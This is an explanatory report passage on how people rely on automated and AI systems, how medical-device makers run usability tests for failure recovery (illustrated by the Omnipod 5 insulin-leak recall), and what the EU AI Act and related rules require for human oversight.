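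Telling people how uncertain a system is has had mixed results. As described earlier, confidence labels brought no overall benefit when students chose between vehicles. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that the level of detail at which uncertainty is shown affects whether people check an answer. When the uncertainty applied to the whole answer, people looked for outside evidence more often when the model was wrong than when it was right, as a designer would want. When it applied to individual relationships within the answer, people were less motivated to check, and one participant said the tool had already summarised the key information.

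None of these experiments tested a machine that displays "cause unknown". The closest evidence comes from the five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), in which participants could decline to answer a question. They almost never declined when they had access to AI advice, although the advice was usually wrong. Rewarding accuracy only partly restored their willingness to decline. A system that guesses at a cause may therefore remove doubts that would have led somebody to call a technician. This is a good reason to display "cause unknown", but it doesn't show what people would do after reading it. The software should base the message on missing measurements rather than a language model's judgement, because language models have proved unreliable at recognising when a cause cannot be determined.

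In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments for and against the answer, 7 points less than when they saw the answer alone. They rated these explanations helpful 72.4% of the time, compared with 83.0% for one-sided explanations, which misled people most. Letting people ask further questions may also help. When Lakkaraju and Bastani let six other law students explore the bail program's rules, including by race and gender, only one trusted it.

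A system can also make people think before they act, for example by delaying its advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which such measures reduced acceptance of wrong advice, but also of right advice. People performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least. Because forced checks can also lead people to reject right advice, a designer should save them for actions that could do serious harm. Before pouring from a kettle, a robot could ask the user to confirm that the mug is upright. The user can check this at a glance, whereas "Are you sure?" doesn't tell them what to check.

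### Betting on a robot and answering a questionnaire

Helpfulness ratings can favour a misleading explanation, so researchers also need to measure what people do. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, the March 2026 study in which people bet on a robot or a coin, did this with real money. Its 326 participants started with $10 and staked $2 before each of three videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in the trash. If *p* is the chance they gave the robot of succeeding, their expected losses were:

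*betting on the robot = $2 × (1 − p)*

*betting on the coin = $2 × 0.5 = $1*

Somebody who wants to keep their money should therefore bet on the robot only if they think it will succeed more than half the time. Participants also rated their confidence in the bet from 1 to 5. The researchers made this rating positive for a bet on the robot and negative for a bet on the coin, so scores ranged from −5 to 5. The table shows the average change in score after the first video for people who saw either a failure without a recovery or a plain success.

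| What the robot did | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Failed to grip the bottle | −3.40 |
| Froze for 15 seconds and gave up | −2.46 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 |
| Put a stapler in the trash | −0.67 |
| Put a reusable thermos in the trash | +0.19 |
| Put the bottle in the trash | +1.31 |

The evidence that the kinds of failure differed was weak after correction for multiple tests. Still, it is worrying for household robots that 42% of the people who saw the thermos video thought the robot had succeeded, although the bottle was still on the table. Owners may lose less confidence in a robot that smoothly does the wrong thing than in one that visibly struggles.

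Everyone then watched two successes. Afterwards, 95% chose the robot with a confidence of at least 3, although this choice involved no money. People whose first video had ended in failure remained somewhat less confident than the others, with an average of 3.88 compared with 4.58.

People lose nothing by answering a trust questionnaire carelessly, and their answers may not match their behaviour. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), people reported the same trust in a very accurate program whether or not its explanations were truthful, but they followed its recommendations more often when the explanations were truthful. A bet is closer to a real decision, but the robot study's score still depends partly on self-report because the bet determines only whether the score is positive or negative.

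The bets also don't show whether people's confidence was justified. The robot succeeded in both later videos, so anyone who ignored the first failure won. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) cites a stricter definition of good reliance, the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. To measure that, an experiment has to give people both kinds of advice, as Palod and colleagues' did. People in that experiment earned money for rejecting wrong answers as well as accepting right ones.

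Questions remain useful because bets alone don't show why people bet as they did. For example, some participants who saw the robot put a marker in a mug wrote that it had disobeyed rather than that it was incapable.

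## Usability tests and legal duties for systems used without training

A maker can find out whether untrained people can recover from a failure only by staging one and watching what they do. Makers of medical devices for home use have an established way of doing this. Their users include patients, parents and other relatives, and a single wrong action can put somebody in hospital.

Two documents describe the process. The first, IEC 62366-1, is an international standard that covers correct use and use errors but not deliberate misuse, according to its publisher, IEC (2015). Medical Device HQ's *How to perform the summative evaluation for medical devices (IEC 62366-1)* explains that the standard's last step is a test of the finished design, which has to provide objective evidence that people can use the device safely. The second is *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical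 Devices* (2016), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, which reviews devices before they go on sale. The agency revised it in August 2026, but the changes mostly concern definitions and paperwork, according to the consultancy Research Collective (2026).

### From a list of tasks to a second test

A manufacturer first lists the tasks users do with the device and identifies the critical ones, which could cause serious harm if done wrongly or not at all. The FDA recommends judging tasks by the severity of the harm rather than its probability, because how often people will make errors is very hard to estimate, and many errors are discovered only by watching people use the device. A list based on frequency might leave out recovery tasks, such as dealing with a failed pump, because patients rarely have to do them.

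The test needs at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. Patients and nurses count as separate groups, and so do children and adults. Diabetes can damage eyesight and nerves, so a test of a diabetes device should include people with these problems. The maker's own employees should not take part. If most customers will get no training, the participants should get none. If customers will get some, the maker should leave a gap of an hour to several days between training and testing, because people forget.

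Participants then use the device alone, without describing their thoughts aloud. The instructions are available, but nobody tells participants to read them. They can phone a helpline if customers will have one, but the person answering must not be in the room or guide them through the task. Observers record errors, repeated attempts, signs of confusion and near misses, in which somebody makes a dangerous error but corrects it in time. An interviewer asks about each problem afterwards. Observations and interviews are both necessary because people often don't notice their own errors and observers can misjudge the reasons for them.

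In an invented example from the guidance, three people testing an infusion pump start to flush its tube while it is still connected to the patient. They say the on-screen options confused them, and two people who made no error mention the same problem. The maker redesigns the screen and tests it again, and nobody makes the error or reports confusion.

The preferred remedy is a change to the design, followed by a safeguard such as an alarm. Warnings and training come last because they rely on memory. A maker whose test reveals a serious error has to provide data showing that the remedy works, and promising better training or a clearer leaflet is not enough. The leaflet's accuracy also matters in every language. In January 2026, a recall began because a Czech insulin pump guide told users to check that the tubing was connected to the body when it should have been disconnected, according to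 recall records copied by beudamed.

### A leak that the pump could not detect

In automated insulin delivery, a sensor measures glucose every few minutes and software adjusts how much insulin a pump gives. The Omnipod 5 has a small pump, called a Pod, that sticks to the skin and that the user replaces every few days. Its users usually receive some training, but they are patients and parents who manage it at home.

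In March 2026 Insulet, which makes the Omnipod 5 insulin pump, began a recall of Pods that might have a tear in their internal tubing. Insulin could leak inside the Pod instead of entering the body. Without enough insulin, blood glucose rises and the patient may develop diabetic ketoacidosis, which can be fatal. FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall* (2026) and *Class 1 Device Recall Omnipod 5 ACE Pump* (2026) describe three situations a patient might face.

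| What happened | What the patient saw | What the patient had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked insulin short-circuited the Pod | A hazard alarm, after which all insulin stopped | Replace the Pod |
| Glucose stayed high and automatic doses reached their limit | An "Automated Delivery Restriction" alert with advice to check blood glucose | Work out that insulin might not be arriving, then replace the Pod |
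| Insulin leaked without triggering either message | High glucose readings that responded poorly to insulin | Suspect the Pod without being prompted, then replace it |

Only the hazard alarm included a direct instruction to replace the Pod. The alert in the second row was a response to lasting high glucose, which has many ordinary causes, such as a large meal or an illness. The alert also switched the system to a "Limited" state. According to a passage from the user guide quoted in a forum thread, *Omnipod 5 alarm*, the system never gives more than the patient's preset background dose in this state, although a patient with high glucose might well expect it to give more.

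The app could also mislead a patient who looked for the cause. Insulet's user guide explains where to find the exact amount of insulin "delivered" in each five-minute interval. These figures presumably show how much the Pod pumped, whether or not the insulin reached the body. The patient could conclude from them that the Pod was working and suspect last night's dinner instead.

Replacing a leaking Pod was the right response, but it could still fail. All the Pods in a box come from the same production lot, so the next one might also be faulty. The danger increased with each consecutive affected Pod. Insulet told users in an updated letter, *URGENT* (2026), to check the lot number and not to rely only on alarms.

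By 17 April, Insulet had reported 476 serious injuries and no deaths. The recall covered 1,240,115 Pods, or about one reported serious injury per 2,600 Pods. The risk from a torn Pod can't be calculated from these figures, because nobody has published how many Pods were torn or used, and some injuries probably went unreported.

A usability test would not have found the tear, which was a manufacturing defect. But a maker can foresee that insulin will sometimes fail to reach the body, since tubing can also bend or come out of the skin. FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall* describes a separate recall that Insulet began in May 2026 over tears just outside the Pod. Patients with these tears might notice wet skin or the smell of insulin, but again might get no alert. A usability test should have shown whether patients could recognise failed delivery from the readings and alerts alone, and what they did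 if the first replacement also failed.

### Staging the leak

The FDA recommends recording each task in a table called a use-related risk analysis. An entry for the leak might look like this.

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| User task | Respond when glucose stays high despite insulin |
| Possible use error | Gives more insulin through the same Pod |
| Hazardous situation | Too little insulin reaches the body |
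| Potential harm | Diabetic ketoacidosis |
| Severity | Serious, possibly fatal |
| Critical task? | Yes |
| Risk control | An alert that names failed delivery as a possible cause |
| Check on the control | A staged leak with untrained users |

Participants could wear a dummy Pod without insulin while a test version of the app displays invented glucose readings. In one scenario, the readings stay high and the alert appears, and in another, they stay high without an alert. In a third, the replacement Pod from the same box also fails. The test also needs a scenario in which the Pod is working and glucose rises after a large meal. Otherwise, a participant who replaces the Pod at every high reading would get a perfect score.

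Noticing a leak is the hardest part to test fairly. A real leak develops over hours while the patient works or sleeps, but participants in a laboratory expect something to go wrong. The maker could let participants take the dummy home for several days. The app could record what they do, because the FDA warns that people's own reports of home use can be incomplete or wrong. Participants with diabetes would need to keep their real treatment separate from the invented readings.

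Failures that are obvious to the user need their own test scenario. In 2025 Tandem corrected software in its Mobi pump that could wrongly detect a fault in the motor that makes the pump vibrate. According to FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* (2025), the pump then stopped giving insulin and cut off the glucose readings. The patient needed another way to take insulin and measure glucose, but did not have to diagnose anything. Test participants should bring whatever they normally carry, because if the maker supplies the backup insulin and glucose meter, the test can't show the main problem, which is that patients may not have them.

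### What to measure

One overall pass rate would hide where people got stuck. The following measures separate the operator's tasks.

| Task | Measure | In the leak test |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Time to notice | Time from the start of the leak until the person first suspects a problem, and the number who never do |
| Make safe | Harmful actions | Relying on more doses through the leaking Pod, or leaving the old Pod active after applying a new one |
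| Diagnose | Correct diagnosis | The person says, in any words, that insulin may not be reaching the body |
| Get it working | Successful recovery | A working Pod is in place and the person checks that glucose is falling |
| Prevent a repeat | Later precautions | The person sets aside the rest of the affected box |
| All of these | Workload | Ratings of mental effort, time pressure and frustration after each fault |
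| All of these | Performance weeks later | The same measures for a new fault after four to six weeks, without a reminder |

If ten people notice the leak and five never do, reporting only that it took an average of two hours to notice leaves out the five in most danger. The FDA advises timing a task only if the maker has decided beforehand that speed matters medically, as it does here.

Testers also need to score diagnosis and recovery separately. A patient who replaces the Pod out of habit may fix the problem without understanding its cause, and then put on another Pod from the same box. Another patient may correctly suspect a leak but have no spare Pod to replace it with.

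If the test shows that many people read the alert as advice to eat less, the maker could reword it as "Glucose is still high after the maximum automatic dose. Insulin may not be reaching your body. Check your blood glucose and your Pod." It could also change "delivered" to "pumped" in the app's history. A second test, with new participants, would have to check that people now suspect the Pod when it leaks and don't throw away working Pods after every large meal.

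### What 15 successes can prove

Suppose 15 people complete this second test without a serious error. If *p* is the share of all users who would make the error, and the participants are a random sample of those users, then:

*chance of seeing no errors = (1 − p)¹⁵*

| Users who would make the error | Chance that a test of 15 people misses it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 4% |
| 1 in 10 | 21% |
| 1 in 20 | 46% |
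| 1 in 100 | 86% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98.5% |

If 15 people complete a usability test without error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 18%, at the usual 95% confidence level. This upper limit is the error rate *p* at which the chance of seeing no errors falls to 5%, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/15). To bring the limit below 1%, the maker would need to test 299 people and see no errors.

The figure of 15 comes partly from a 2003 study by Faulkner, in which 60 people used the same software. Random samples of 15 of them found an average of 97% of the known problems, and never less than 90%. This is consistent with the table because the known problems were only those seen among the 60 people, and a problem that affects one user in 1,000 would probably not have appeared. The FDA describes the test as mainly qualitative. It works well for finding common problems and their causes but poorly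 for showing that an error is rare.

A maker could supplement usability testing by showing the new alert to several hundred people online and asking what they would do next. This is inexpensive and can detect a common misreading, but it gives little evidence of how the same people would act at three in the morning. To find rarer problems, the maker has to monitor the product after it goes on sale, which is how Insulet says it found the torn tubing.

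### When a regulator asks for the results

FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), a town hall for manufacturers, explains the three-category system that took effect on 1 August 2026 under the agency's non-binding guidance. The agency expects to see new validation tests only in the third category, for example when an implanted pump with a history of use errors gets a new touchscreen that affects critical tasks. A short summary is enough if a change does not affect the users, the interface, the instructions or the way people use the device.

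One of the agency's examples in the lowest category is a better algorithm for detecting lesions in the gut that leaves the screen unchanged. That category is reasonable if doctors use the results in the same way. But in a device that acts by itself, a new algorithm can cause automation surprises even if the buttons and screens stay the same. If a maker changes when a pump raises or limits doses, it should therefore treat this as a change for the user. The maker's general duty to manage risks applies in every category.

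### Duties to deployers and to the person at the controls

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires makers of systems classed as high-risk to give deployers, the organisations or people using a system professionally, clear instructions about its abilities, limits, known risks and oversight. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them. As appropriate, the people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, resist relying on it too much, override it and stop it safely.

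These two articles do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, 2026) and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone uses such as recruitment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have EU safety rules. Most systems on the market by then will be exempt unless their makers significantly change the design.

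The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. A hospital that uses an AI-controlled pump is a deployer, and Article 26 requires it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training, but a parent who uses the same pump at home is not a deployer. Article 14 still governs how the maker designs the pump, but it describes oversight by people whom a deployer has chosen, and it is unclear how this works in a home without a deployer.

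Other laws deal with the person at the controls more directly.

| Rule | What it requires for that person | Application |
|---|---|---|
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Devices for lay people must suit their skills and circumstances and, where appropriate, let them check that the device will work as intended | Since May 2021 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Instructions must suit the education that can be expected of non-professional users, who must get essential safety information on paper | From 20 January 2027 |
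| UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping | The car must show whether the system is on, warn the driver to take over and bring itself to a stop if the driver does not respond | Since January 2021, in countries that apply it |

The Machinery Regulation also requires, where relevant, that machines with some autonomy and evolving behaviour communicate to operators, in a comprehensible way, what they are going to do and why. This could cover a household robot that learns. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) lists machinery as a special case, so the AI Act's 2028 date may not apply to makers of such robots.

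In cars approved under UN Regulation No. 157, the driver normally has at least ten seconds after a take-over request before the car begins its stopping manoeuvre. The rule requires the car to stop safely if the driver does not respond, even if the reason is that they misunderstood the display. It does not require a minimum share of ordinary drivers to take over correctly. The United States does not yet have an equivalent federal standard.

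### What the rules leave untested

None of these European and UN rules sets a success rate for recovery by untrained people. A maker could design a stop button carefully and describe it in the instructions without learning how many users can find it during a fault. Usability testing of medical devices comes closest to measuring this, but the maker chooses which rare failures to stage, and the FDA's guidance does not call for repeating the test several weeks later.

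Many systems that cause automation surprises also fall outside the high-risk rules. Hotel-booking agents and ordinary heating controllers, for example, will usually not count as high-risk. The sales manager whose agent booked the wrong night therefore has no right under Article 13 to instructions about the agent's limits, or under Article 14 to a design that lets her stop it.

Tests of one product can also miss faults that arise between products. In another recall from March 2026 listed by beudamed, a problem between an insulin pump's software and another company's glucose sensor could delay readings and then switch the pump to dosing without the sensor. After the switch, the pump corrected for high or low glucose only if the user entered a reading by hand. To find out whether patients notice this switch, a maker would have to test the pump and sensor together and interrupt the readings.
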